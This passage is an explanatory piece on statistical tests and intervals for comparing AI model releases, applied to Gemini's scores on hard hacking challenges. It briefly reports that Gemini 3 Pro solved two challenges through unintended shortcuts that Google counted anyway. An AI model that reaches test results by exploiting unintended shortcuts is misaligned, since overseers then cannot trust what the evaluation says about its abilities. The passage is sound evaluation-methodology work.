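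The two p-values differ because the tests treat different things as interchangeable. Fisher's test treats the 24 results as coming from 24 unrelated problems, 12 for each release, and distributes the five successes among them at random. Each success given to the newer release leaves it one fewer place for the next, so the probability that it gets all five is 12/24 × 11/23 × 10/22 × 9/21 × 8/20 = 0.0186, which doubles to 0.037. McNemar's test keeps each success with its own problem and randomizes only which release achieved it. The newer release gets each success with probability 1/2, so the probability that it gets all five is 1/32, which doubles to 0.0625.

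Fisher's test checks whether two independent sets of results could have come from the same success rate. It would suit an evaluation that gave each release its own 12 problems, newly drawn from the same class. The McNemar test uses problems that both releases attempted and checks whether the changes in outcome lean in one direction more than chance would explain.

When both releases attempt the same problems, Fisher's test usually errs in the opposite direction, by missing real changes. Suppose the earlier release solved 8 of 20 problems and the newer one solved the same 8 plus 6 more. McNemar's exact test compares the 6 problems that only the newer release solved with the 0 that only the earlier one solved, and gives a p-value of 0.031. Fisher's test gives 0.11 because it allows for the possibility that one release got easier problems, which can't happen when the problems are the same.

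### Tests that give up some caution

Several tests lose less power to conservatism, but each weakens a guarantee. The simplest change is the mid-p correction, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, plus the full probability of all more extreme results. For a 5–0 split, no result is more extreme, so the p-value halves from 0.0625 to 0.031, and five status changes become enough for significance.

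Unlike the exact test, the mid-p test does not guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The rate is 6.3% when five problems change status, 3.1% for six, 1.6% for seven, 7.0% for eight and 3.9% for nine. But the number of changes is not known before the evaluation. Averaged over the possible numbers, the rate for two equally capable releases on 12 problems is at most about 4.6%, however likely the problems are to change status. With a 30% chance of change per problem, it is 1.3%, against 0.3% for the exact test. Arawjo made the mid-p McNemar test the default in evalstats for comparing pass-or-fail results, after simulating how often the candidate tests raised false alarms and detected real differences.

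Barnard's test, from 1945, is an alternative to Fisher's for independent attempts. Fisher's calculation treated the total of 9 successes as fixed and covered only the ways to divide them between the two versions. AISI didn't fix that total in advance, and it could have been anything from 0 to 20. Barnard's test covers all 121 possible pairs of scores for two versions with ten attempts each. It assumes both versions have the same success rate, ranks the pairs by how many standard errors separate the two scores, and adds up the probabilities of all pairs at least as extreme as the observed one. The true shared rate is unknown, so the test repeats this calculation for every rate from 0% to 100% and uses the largest result as the p-value.

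Boschloo's test, from 1970, follows the same steps as Barnard's but ranks the pairs by their Fisher p-values. Its p-value is therefore never higher than Fisher's, though Barnard's can be.

The table applies the tests to AISI's counts and to an invented case in which the newer version finished 8 attempts instead of 6.

| Test | 3 of 10 against 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 against 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.37 | 0.070 |
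| Fisher with mid-p | 0.22 | 0.038 |
| Barnard | 0.26 | 0.041 |
| Boschloo | 0.26 | 0.041 |

None of them makes the real result significant. For the invented one, the choice of test decides the verdict.

Unlike the mid-p correction, Barnard's and Boschloo's tests guarantee an overall false-alarm rate of at most 5%. They don't guarantee that the rate stays below 5% for every possible total number of successes. For example, a test that rejects for 3 successes against 8 raises a false alarm in 7.0% of experiments with exactly 11 successes, which is offset by lower rates at other totals. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether the stricter guarantee is worth its drawbacks. If an evaluator fixed the number of attempts in advance but not the number of successes, the overall rate describes the actual experiment, and Boschloo's test seems the better choice.

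The same idea works when both releases attempt the same problems. The exact McNemar test needs at least six status changes to reach significance because it treats the number of changes as fixed. A test that also allows for the other numbers of changes possible with 12 problems, and again takes the worst case, gives a 5–0 split a p-value of 0.039.

An evaluator with a 5–0 result on 12 problems could therefore report a p-value of 0.0625 from the exact McNemar test, 0.039 from this alternative, or 0.031 from the mid-p version. The evaluator can defend any of these tests if they chose it before seeing the results, but not if they tried all three and reported the lowest p-value. All three use the same evidence, so a result that depends on the choice of test is borderline.

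### Intervals for the size of the difference

A p-value doesn't show how large a change might be, and for a safety decision the size matters more. For The Last Ones, the observed difference between the two versions is 30 percentage points. The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the difference, where the standard error is the square root of the sum of the two success rates' squared standard errors. This interval runs from −12 to +72 points, and it has the same weaknesses on small samples as the Wald interval for a single score.

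Newcombe's 1998 method builds an interval for the difference from the Wilson intervals for the two scores, which are 11% to 60% for 3 of 10 and 31% to 83% for 6 of 10. The lower limit depends on how far the newer version's rate could fall (from 60% to 31%) and how far the earlier version's could rise (from 30% to 60%). The method takes the square root of the sum of the squares of these distances, rather than adding them directly, because both scores are unlikely to be wrong by that much at once. The result is 42 points, so the lower limit is 30 − 42, or −12 points. The same calculation with the opposite limits gives an upper limit of +60 points.

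The Bayesian method updates a uniform prior for each version separately and draws many pairs of rates from the two updated distributions. The middle 95% of the differences runs from about −14 to +60 points. By any of these methods, the newer version could be slightly worse at the attack or much better.

The Bayesian method also gives a direct probability that one release is better than the other, which Bowyer and colleagues regard as one of its main advantages. For the two versions of Mythos Preview, this probability is 90%. It doesn't conflict with the p-value of 0.37, which is calculated by assuming that the versions are equally good. The 90% is based on a prior in which each version's success rate could be anything, independently of the other's. That is implausible for two checkpoints of one model, and a prior in which their success rates were likely to be similar would give more weight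 to small differences in either direction.

For shared problems, the interval has to take the pairing into account. Tango's interval, also from 1998, does for the difference what the Wilson interval does for one score. It takes each possible true difference, finds the rates of gain and loss that best fit the results given that difference, works out the standard error they imply, and keeps the difference if the observed one lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. Newcombe proposed a version of his method for pairs, which adjusts the combined distance for the correlation between the releases' results. A third option, from Bonett and Price, adds one imaginary gain and one imaginary loss to the results and then uses the ordinary formula. For the release that went from 0 to 5 of 12, a rise of 42 points, they give:

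| Method | 95% interval for the rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Newcombe, paired | 9 to 68 |
| Tango | 7 to 68 |
| Bonett-Price | 4 to 68 |

All three intervals exclude zero, although the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.0625 for the same result. They differ from the exact test because they use a normal approximation. For a difference of zero, Tango's calculation reduces to the large-sample McNemar test, which divides the excess of gains over losses by the square root of the number of status changes. With five gains and no losses, this gives 5/√5, or 2.24 standard errors, and a p-value of 0.025.

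The Clopper-Pearson interval agrees with the exact test, but it estimates a different quantity, the share of status changes that are gains. For five gains out of five, it runs from 48% to 100%, which just includes the 50% expected if nothing had changed. An evaluator who reports an exact p-value beside a Tango interval should explain the mismatch, or readers may think one of them is a mistake.

### How the methods performed in simulations

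Bowyer and colleagues tested several of these methods on simulated pairs of models whose true success rates they knew. They used the same four test sizes as in their simulation of single scores, from 3 to 100 questions. In the first set of simulations, they drew each model's true rate at random between 0% and 100% and generated the two models' results independently. On small tests, the large-sample formula gave intervals that contained the true difference far less often than they should have. Bayesian intervals contained it about as often as they should have at every test size.

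Bowyer and colleagues also tested intervals for the odds ratio derived from Fisher's test. A model's odds are its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, so 6 of 10 against 3 of 10 gives an odds ratio of (6/4)/(3/7), or 3.5. These intervals are guaranteed to have at least the stated coverage, but they were much wider than necessary. With 10 questions, 17% were infinitely wide, and with 3 questions, 43.5% were. A 1969 result cited in the paper helps explain the extra width. It shows that Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis that starts from an extreme prior, in which one model always succeeds and the other always fails.

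The second set of simulations represented two models answering the same questions. To make the results correlated, Bowyer and colleagues drew a pair of numbers from a two-dimensional bell curve for each question and counted a model as correct if its number was above zero. The correlation varied but was usually positive. On small sets, the coverage of the large-sample and bootstrap intervals was again much too low. A Bayesian method that modelled the correlation did best, and they recommend it. They consider the simpler Bayesian method, which ignores the pairing, a reasonable substitute.

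The main simulations by Bowyer and colleagues drew the two models' true rates independently, so large differences were common. Successive versions of one model would be expected to differ less, so for comparing similar releases, one of the additional checks matters more than the headline result. When the two models had equal true rates, the paired large-sample interval had about the same coverage as the Bayesian one. The Bayesian method's advantage appeared as the true difference grew. Bowyer and colleagues also left out Newcombe's method. They acknowledge that it is better than the large-sample formula, but object that it is harder to implement and missing from standard software libraries. Their results are a good reason to avoid the large-sample formula, but do not show that the Bayesian method beats the best alternatives.

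Arawjo tested some of those alternatives on sets of up to 100 questions and disagrees with the recommendation. In these simulations, the Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method, controlled false alarms better, and ran much faster. Arawjo also objects that the Bayesian method performs worse beyond about 125 questions. This hardly affects dangerous-capability evaluations, which are rarely that large. The weaker worst-case coverage does affect them, because a developer comparing two releases has one pair of true success rates and can't know whether the method works badly for that pair. The findings on the bootstrap are consistent across both studies. In Arawjo's simulations of pass-or-fail results on shared questions, no bootstrap interval reached its stated coverage, even with 100 questions.

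Arawjo's minimum of 15 questions for evalstats also applies to comparisons. Arawjo describes the cutoff as only loosely based on the simulations. It also reflects another study's finding about a technique for correcting automated graders, which is irrelevant to a script that checks for a secret string.

The cutoff makes sense for software that automatically picks a method for people who may not know its limits. It is less persuasive as a general rule, because the exact McNemar test, like the Clopper-Pearson interval, keeps its guarantee on a set of any size. With so few problems, though, the test can almost never give a significant result, because at least half of the problems would have to change status.

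## Did Gemini's cyber score rise between releases?

During 2025 Google published scores for several Gemini releases on 12 hard hacking challenges, and the number solved rose from 0 to 11. The rise over the whole period is too large to be luck. The evidence is weaker for the last step, from 6 to 11, which Google describes as showing "significantly stronger capabilities". (The p-values, intervals and probabilities below are calculations made here from the published counts. Google gives none for these comparisons.)

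### The published counts

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the challenges. The Google DeepMind team studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and looked for the stages of an attack that are hardest for humans. It then wrote 50 challenges with outside organisations to test those stages. In each, the model receives a goal, a description of the target system and a command line, and has to find a hidden string. Two of the challenges are trivial, 8 are easy, 28 are medium and 12 are hard. The hard ones require several insights and can be difficult even for experienced professionals. Google later called the set its "key skills" benchmark.

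| Release | Hard challenges solved, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (March 2025) | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (May 2025) | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (later version) | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 |

The first count comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, and the next two from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The count of 11 comes from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), which compares it with 6 for "Gemini 2.5 models". The 6 was Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that family, reports that the model could not complete roughly half of the medium and hard challenges consistently.

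The 12 challenges appear to be the same throughout. In November, Google said the 50-challenge set was the one in its earlier model cards, and the May card lists the same numbers of easy, medium and hard challenges as Rodriguez and colleagues do.

The first count may be 1 instead of 0. Rodriguez and colleagues report 0 of 12 in their text, but their list of completed challenges includes a hard one, with a success rate of 10%. Google says it counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and under that rule the count should be 1.

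Google expected the 12 hard challenges to become too easy, so it worked with the same outside developer on a second, more realistic set of 13. Each simulates a complete attack with several stages, such as exploring a network, exploiting a weakness, mapping what lies behind it and exploiting another. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. In March 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 1 of 13 hard challenges, but those were different challenges from Hack The Box, a hacking practice site, so the two results do not show a decline.

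Google released less detail about the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Google ran its safety tests but published only a quick summary. According to that summary, the model reached the same alert thresholds as Gemini 3 Pro and no new ones. *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents, links the cyber alert to greater capabilities than the predecessor's. The alert alone can't show an increase, because Gemini 3 Pro had triggered it too.

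The 12 hard challenges can show little improvement in a later release because Gemini 3 Pro left only one unsolved. Even a perfect score would add just one solved challenge, giving a p-value of 1. The same limit applies to Gemini 4 Argon, a newer model whose safety report Google published in October 2026. The newer set of 13 challenges leaves more room for improvement. A release that solved 6 of them would differ significantly from Gemini 3 Pro, with a p-value of 0.031.

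### Five gains, or six gains and a loss

The exact McNemar test needs the number of challenges that each model solved and the other failed. Google's reports give only total scores, but for the rise from 6 to 11 there are just two possibilities, because Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges. If Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed the remaining one, Gemini 3 Pro gained five challenges and lost none, and the p-value is 0.0625. If Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it, Gemini 3 Pro gained six and lost one, and the p-value is 0.125.

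Neither p-value is below 0.05. The 5–0 split seems more likely, because the weaker release will usually fail a challenge that the stronger one fails. Google could settle this by saying whether Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the one challenge that the stronger release failed.

The test had little chance of finding a significant rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro had left only six challenges unsolved, and the smallest split that reaches 0.05 is 6–0, so only a perfect score by the newer release would have been significant. A p-value of 0.0625 is therefore a poor reason to think that the two releases are equally good at hacking.

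The size of the rise is very uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro's solve rate was 42 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The Bonett-Price interval for this difference runs from 4 to 68 points if Gemini 3 Pro alone solved five challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro alone solved none, and from −2 to 73 points if those counts were six and one.

The result also depends on which version of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the baseline. Compared with the May version, which solved 4, the split would be 7–0 (p = 0.016) or 8–1 (p = 0.039), and the rise would be significant either way. Google used the later, higher-scoring version, which is a fairer comparison and makes a significant rise harder to show.

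A developer that chose its baseline after seeing the scores could often make a new model look better. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Google of switching baselines in its report on Argon, using Gemini 3.8 Flash for some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro for others so that the new model always came out ahead. His clearest example is about sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its users), not hacking.

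Both p-values for the step from 6 to 11 also assume that the status changes are independent, which may not be true. Rodriguez and colleagues describe 18 of their 50 challenges as variants of the other 32. Six of the nine challenges on their list of successes require the model to search or encrypt a large file system without triggering a detection system. These six differ only in the action, the detection system and whether the model can see how the detection works. Rodriguez and colleagues don't say how many of the 12 hard challenges are variants of one another. If two of the five gains came from the same new skill, the evidence would be closer to a 4–0 split, with a p-value of 0.125.

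### Six analyses of the same scores

Someone who analysed these scores with a different method could reach a different verdict.

| Analysis | If the split was 5–0 | If the split was 6–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Large-sample z test | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Exact McNemar test | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Exact McNemar test, one-sided | 0.031 | 0.0625 |
| McNemar test with mid-p | 0.031 | 0.070 |
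| Bayesian probability that the newer release is better | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The z test, a common textbook method, starts from the overall success rate of 71% (17 of 24). If both releases had that true rate and each had attempted a separate set of 12 challenges, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 18.6 percentage points. The observed difference of 41.7 points is 2.25 standard errors, which gives the p-value of 0.025.

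Fisher's test uses the same two totals and gives a p-value almost three times as high. Barnard's test, which is exact, gives 0.029, so the large-sample approximation explains little of this gap. Most of the gap arises because Fisher's test treats the total of 17 successes as fixed. The newer release's number of successes can then take only eight values, from 5 to 12, so the p-value can change only in large steps. The observed result alone contributes its full probability, 3.2%, to the p-value.

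Both tests support a claim about two independent samples from a wider class, so neither fits two releases that attempted the same challenges.

The three versions of the McNemar test fit this comparison, and they support a claim about the direction of the changes on these shared challenges. The one-sided version gives a p-value of 0.031 for a 5–0 split, but an evaluator can rely on it only if they chose it before seeing the results. Google's report names no test for this comparison. The mid-p version gives the same p-value with a weaker guarantee against false alarms.

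The Bayesian figure estimates the probability that the newer release is better by any amount. The probability of an improvement of at least 10 points is lower, about 94%. The calculation ignores that the releases were tested on the same challenges, and its independent uniform priors are as implausible here as they were for the two versions of Mythos Preview.

The exact two-sided McNemar test is the best choice for a reader who did not plan an analysis in advance. By that test, the counts are moderate evidence of a rise but fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The other methods make different assumptions about how the results arose, or accept a weaker guarantee.

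### The two shortcuts

Gemini 3 Pro solved two of its 11 challenges through unintended shortcuts. Google's experts read the records of those attempts and concluded that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, because the shortcuts made them only slightly easier. Google therefore counted both, saying it preferred to err on the side of caution.

Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's score is 9 of 12, and the p-value could range from 0.25, for a 3–0 split, to 0.51, for a 6–3 split. But this calculation is too harsh if Gemini 2.5 Pro used the same shortcuts, because it removes successes from only one release. A fairer check would drop the two challenges for both releases. Gemini 3 Pro would then have solved 9 of the remaining 10, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have solved 4, 5 or 6, depending on how many of the dropped challenges it had solved. The p-value could then range from 0.0625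 to 0.375.

Google's caution makes sense for deciding how dangerous Gemini 3 Pro is. If the experts are right that the model could have solved both challenges properly, leaving them out would understate its ability. If the experts are wrong, counting the challenges mainly leads to some unnecessary safeguards. But counting them also makes it look more certain that the new model is better than the old one. A developer could report the count both ways, or close the shortcuts and rerun both releases on those two challenges. A rerun would replace the experts' judgement about what the model could probably do with evidence of what it did.

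### From the first count to the last

The comparison between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro is much clearer. If the earlier model solved none of the 12 challenges and the later one solved 11, the split is 11–0 and the p-value is about 0.001. The doubts about individual challenges barely matter. If Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved one, the p-value would be 0.002 or 0.006. If the two shortcut solutions were also excluded, it would be 0.008 or 0.021.

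None of the steps in the table is significant. The p-value is 0.125 for the rise from 0 to 4, 1 between the two versions that scored 4, at least 0.5 for the rise from 4 to 6, and at least 0.0625 for the rise from 6 to 11. A developer that compared each release only with the previous one could therefore miss a rise from solving almost no hard challenges to solving almost all of them. Also comparing new releases with a fixed early one would help avoid this.

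The long comparison shows that the system Google tested in November was far better at these challenges than Gemini 2.0 Flash, the one described in March. But it can't separate the effects of the newer generation, the larger model and the better tools. Gemini 2.0 Flash is a smaller, faster kind of model than the Pro releases, and it was limited to 30 commands per attempt and had only a command line to work with.

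### "Significantly stronger capabilities"

Google's November report says "statistically significant" when discussing biology and manipulation, but only "significantly" in the cyber section, where it presumably means "much". That is a fair description of the scores, since 11 is nearly twice 6. But readers who know the technical meaning could easily take it as a statistical claim, which would be wrong by the exact two-sided test.

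The larger problem is the word "capabilities", which attributes the whole difference to the model. According to an appendix to the report, Google gave Gemini 3 Pro longer attempts than earlier models and several additional tools, including web search, and the number of attempts per challenge also differed. Google acknowledges that these changes prevent a strict comparison. It says it cares more about measuring the newest models accurately than about keeping the tests the same, because older models are further from the critical levels. That priority is sensible for a safety assessment, but the changes weaken any claim about how much the model itself improved. It would have been more careful to write that Gemini 3 Pro, with better tools and more steps, solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6.

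### Did the safety decision need a significance test?

Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro met the cyber alert threshold, the score that triggers a closer risk assessment, but didn't reach the critical capability level.

The first conclusion didn't require comparing releases, because an alert threshold is a fixed score that each release either meets or doesn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already triggered the cyber alert in March 2025, when it solved only 4 of the 12 hard challenges. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. If the threshold stayed the same, Gemini 3 Pro would have met it with or without the two shortcuts. But Google revised its framework in September 2025 and doesn't publish the threshold score, so outsiders can't check whether it changed.

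The second conclusion is harder to defend, mostly for reasons unrelated to the rise from 6 to 11. In May, Google argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the critical level because it still struggled with most of the hard challenges, which Google described as representative of real-world scenarios. By November a model had solved nearly all of them, and Google relied on the 13 new challenges instead. Google had also changed the definition of the critical level, from cutting the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more to helping attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

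Google had planned the harder set in anticipation of better models, though relying on it could look like changing the test because of the result. The original challenges test single steps of an attack, so solving nearly all of them doesn't show that a model can combine the steps. But the critical level covers help to human attackers as well as attacks that a model carries out alone, and a person working with the model could supply the steps it fails at. Google itself says that automating even part of the key skills could reduce the resources an attacker needs. The 13 failures are therefore better evidence that Gemini 3 Pro can't complete such attacks alone than that it can't give serious help with them.

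The small number of challenges matters more here than it did for the alert threshold, because if Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, its rules require it to say so and apply safeguards. With 13 failures, it can rule out only success rates above about 21%. Google doesn't say what success rate on the new challenges would correspond to the critical level, so there is no way to judge whether that bound is low enough.

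Google had evidence besides the count. Its cybersecurity experts reviewed the results before deciding. Outside testers found that the model was faster than people at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code), but had more difficulty with hard ones. Google also kept its cyber safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro, which reduces the harm if its judgement was wrong.

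A test of the difference between releases would matter if a developer skipped a new assessment because the score had not clearly risen. The usual 5% standard would have been dangerous for that purpose, because a developer that waited for a significant result from the exact McNemar test would have treated a model that solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges as no more capable than one that solved 6.

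## How does the pass threshold change the result?

Google counted a hacking challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, but it did not give every Gemini release the same number of attempts. Under this pass threshold, a release that gets more attempts will tend to solve more challenges even if it is no better at hacking. Other thresholds have different faults, and each of them throws away information that an analysis of the individual attempts would keep. (The probabilities, p-values and intervals below are calculations made here, except where the text credits them to a source.)

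### At least one success in k attempts

Suppose a release has probability p of succeeding on each attempt at a problem, and the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails all k attempts is (1 − p)^k, so the probability that the problem counts as solved is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For a release with a 2% chance of success on each attempt at each of 12 problems, the formula gives:

| Attempts per problem | Chance that a problem counts as solved | Average number solved, out of 12 |
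|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2.2 |
| 30 | 45% | 5.5 |
| 75 | 78% | 9.4 |
| 100 | 87% | 10.4 |
| 200 | 98% | 11.8 |

An evaluator who raised the number of attempts from 10 to 200 could therefore see the score rise from 2 of 12 to 12 of 12 with an unchanged model. The exact McNemar test gives this 10–0 split a p-value of 0.002, which makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the test can't show whether the model improved or just had more attempts. The range in the table is realistic, since Google reports making between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty.

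### How many attempts did each Gemini release get?

An appendix to Google's November 2025 report gives the numbers:

| Release | Attempts per challenge |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro | 10 to 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 50 on hard challenges, 32 to 46 on others |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 |

Google says it made more attempts with newer models to get a better signal on tasks with a low probability of success. It also says that Gemini 3 Pro benefited from "increased attempt budgets" compared with earlier generations. Gemini 3 Pro did have more attempts than the 2.0 models, but it had fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

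For the rise from 6 to 11 solved challenges, the unequal attempts therefore put the newer release at a disadvantage, though probably a small one. Going from 75 attempts to 100 raises the chance of solving a challenge by at most 10.5 percentage points, at a success rate of about 1.1% per attempt. Over 12 challenges, having 25 fewer attempts lowered Gemini 3 Pro's expected total by at most about 1.3 solved challenges. So the number of attempts doesn't explain the rise, although the longer attempts and additional tools still might.

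The longer comparison, between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, looks weaker than its p-value of about 0.001 indicates. Suppose the model had never improved and had the same chance of success on every hard challenge. It would need a success rate of 3.3% per attempt to solve an average of 11 of the 12 challenges with 75 attempts at each. With 10 attempts at each, it would solve 3.4 on average, and it would solve none or one in about 11% of evaluations. With 30 attempts, it would solve 7.6 on average, and it would solve none or one in about 1 in 7,000 evaluations.

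The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether Gemini 2.0 Flash had 10 or 30 attempts at the hard challenges, and Google gives only the range. However, this explanation is most plausible if the challenges were equally difficult. If some were much easier than others, an unchanged model would probably have solved the easy ones within 10 attempts.

### Making the attempts equal

The cleanest fix is to rerun the earlier release with the new number of attempts. If that is too expensive, or the model is no longer available, evaluators can instead estimate how many problems the release with more attempts would have solved with fewer.

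The quantity they need is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show that putting the observed success rate into the formula above consistently underestimates pass@k. Chance errors in the observed rate don't cancel out, because pass@k rises more slowly at higher success rates. A rate that is too high raises the estimate by less than a rate that is too low by the same amount lowers it.

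Chen and colleagues instead use all the attempts directly. Suppose a release made n attempts at a problem and c of them succeeded. If someone picks k of those n attempts at random, the probability of picking only failures is C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), so the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

For a problem with 2 successes in 75 attempts, the estimator gives a pass@10 of 25.0%, while the shortcut gives 23.7%. The estimator is unbiased, so its average over many repeated evaluations equals the true pass@10. Adding up the estimates for all 12 problems gives the average number the release would solve with 10 attempts at each.

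This method can only convert a result to a smaller number of attempts. Ten failures can't show what 75 attempts would have produced, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% per attempt, and at that rate a release would almost certainly succeed at least once in 75. Evaluators who expect to compare a release with later ones therefore have a reason to make more attempts than they need at the time.

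They also have to keep the number of successes on each problem. Google's report gives only the number of challenges that each release solved, so readers can't equalise the number of attempts themselves. With the full counts, readers could calculate pass@75 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive an exact formula for how much a problem's pass@k estimate varies by chance, so each estimate could have an error bar.

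### What each rule discards

Giving both releases the same number of attempts only partly fixes the any-success rule. Suppose one release solves a problem in 1 of 30 attempts and the next solves it in 25 of 30. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 1 in 8 billion, but the rule records no change because both releases solved the problem at least once. If successes on another problem rise from 0 in 30 to 1 in 30, the rule records a gain even though the p-value is 1.

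A majority rule, which requires more than half of the attempts to succeed, gets both of these cases right. It makes the same kind of mistake elsewhere, because it records no gain for a rise from 1 to 15 successes in 30 but does record one for a rise from 15 to 16. Averaging the success rates avoids a cut-off within each problem, so a release that succeeds in 25 of 30 attempts at a problem adds 0.83 to its score.

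The table shows what each rule does with five attempts at a problem.

| Success rate per attempt | Solved under "at least one of five" | Solved under "at least three of five" | Average contribution to an averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | less than 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.10 |
| 30% | 83% | 16% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | more than 99.9% | 99% | 0.90 |

The any-success rule is most sensitive to improvements at low success rates and hardly sensitive to those above 50%. The majority rule is most sensitive around 50%. Only the averaged score is equally sensitive to an improvement of a given size at any success rate.

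The rule also determines what an alert threshold means. A release with a 30% success rate at each of 12 problems would score about 10 on average under the any-success rule, about 2 under the majority rule and 3.6 under the averaged rule. If the alert threshold were 8, the release would usually trigger a closer assessment under the any-success rule and almost never under the other two. A developer that changes its pass threshold therefore has to change its alert threshold too if it wants to keep the same safety standard.

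The best rule depends partly on how the evaluators grade the problems. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) used five attempts at each question and applied both rules. It required one correct answer for open-ended mathematics but three for multiple-choice science, where a guess is more likely to succeed. A model that guesses at random among ten options has a 10% chance of being right on each attempt. As the table shows, it would "solve" 41% of questions under the any-success rule and fewer than 1% under the majority rule.

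The rule should also match the threat. Someone trying to break into a network may need only one success, and the any-success rule describes that danger well if failed attempts use few resources and go unnoticed. It works poorly if the first failure would alert the defenders, or if the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one. For example, a person following laboratory instructions may not know which of ten protocols is correct. For cases that require consistency, Milletarì and Kundu discuss a stricter measure called pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. A release that succeeds on 90% of attempts would succeed ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

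The any-success rule can be the right choice for deciding whether a release is dangerous. But it is a poor way to measure how much one release differs from another, because it leaves out nearly all the attempts after the first success. A developer can use it for the alert threshold and still compare releases by their success rates.

### A permutation test on success rates

The simplest way to compare the success rates is to calculate the change on each problem, then estimate how often chance would produce changes that lean so far in one direction. If nothing has changed and both releases had the same number of attempts, the two releases' results on any problem could just as easily have been swapped, which would reverse the sign of the difference.

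A sign-flip permutation test adds up the observed differences under every possible assignment of plus and minus signs. With 12 problems, there are 2^12, or 4,096, assignments. The two-sided p-value is the share of assignments whose total is at least as far from zero as the observed total.

If the success rate rose on all 12 problems, only the observed assignment and its exact opposite are that extreme, so the p-value is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. If it rose on 11 problems and fell on one, the p-value depends on the sizes of the changes, because a large fall can outweigh several gains but a small one has little effect.

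The exact McNemar test is the special case of the sign-flip test in which each release either solves a problem or doesn't. Every difference is then +1, −1 or 0, and flipping the signs gives the same p-value as tossing a coin for each problem whose status changed. Both tests need at least six changed problems to reach significance at the 0.05 level, but the sign-flip test on success counts treats a rise from 3 successes to 40 as a change, while the pass rule treats that problem as solved both times.

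Comparing success rates on each challenge could have settled the comparison between the two Gemini releases. The exact McNemar test gave a p-value of 0.0625 for the 5–0 split and excluded the six challenges that both releases solved. If Gemini 3 Pro also had a higher success rate on each of those six, there would be 11 rises and one tie, and the p-value would be about 0.001. Google must have the success counts for each challenge, because it needed them to apply its pass rule.

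Before running the test, Google would have to equalize the number of attempts per challenge, for example by randomly picking 75 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 100 attempts at each. Unequal attempts can make the observed success rate more likely to rise than to fall even when the model's ability is unchanged. This is easy to overlook because the observed rate is an unbiased estimate for any number of attempts. If a model with a 2% success rate on all 12 problems gets 10 attempts at each and then 200, on most problems it will score 0 of 10 and then a few successes in 200, which looks like a small improvement. About 7% of the time it will appear to improve on all 12, and the test will give a p-value of 0.0005 although nothing has changed.

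### Why pooling the attempts exaggerates the evidence

Pooling attempts across problems is as misleading when comparing two releases as it was for the 130 failures at 13 problems. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate ordinary software, objects to a single pooled success rate for the same reason.

In an invented example, two releases each make 30 attempts at each of 12 problems, or 360 attempts per release. Both succeed 15 times at each of ten problems. The earlier release never solves the other two, while the newer one has learned a trick that solves them every time. The earlier release therefore has 150 successes and the newer one has 210. A large-sample test of these totals gives a p-value of about 0.000008, and the 95% interval for the improvement in success rate runs from 9 to 24 percentage points.

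The sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.5, because only two problems changed and two changes have an even chance of going the same way. An interval that treats the change on each problem as a single observation runs from −8 to +41 points.

The newer release has certainly improved at those two problems. To make a claim about only these 12 problems, the evaluators should use all the attempts, comparing the releases within each problem and then combining the results. For a claim about hacking in general, the only evidence that the trick is useful comes from two of the 12 problems.

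Milletarì and Kundu express the point as a formula. Let M be the number of problems and N the number of attempts at each. Problem i has a true success rate ρ_i, and these rates vary from problem to problem with variance τ². The variance of the average success rate is then:

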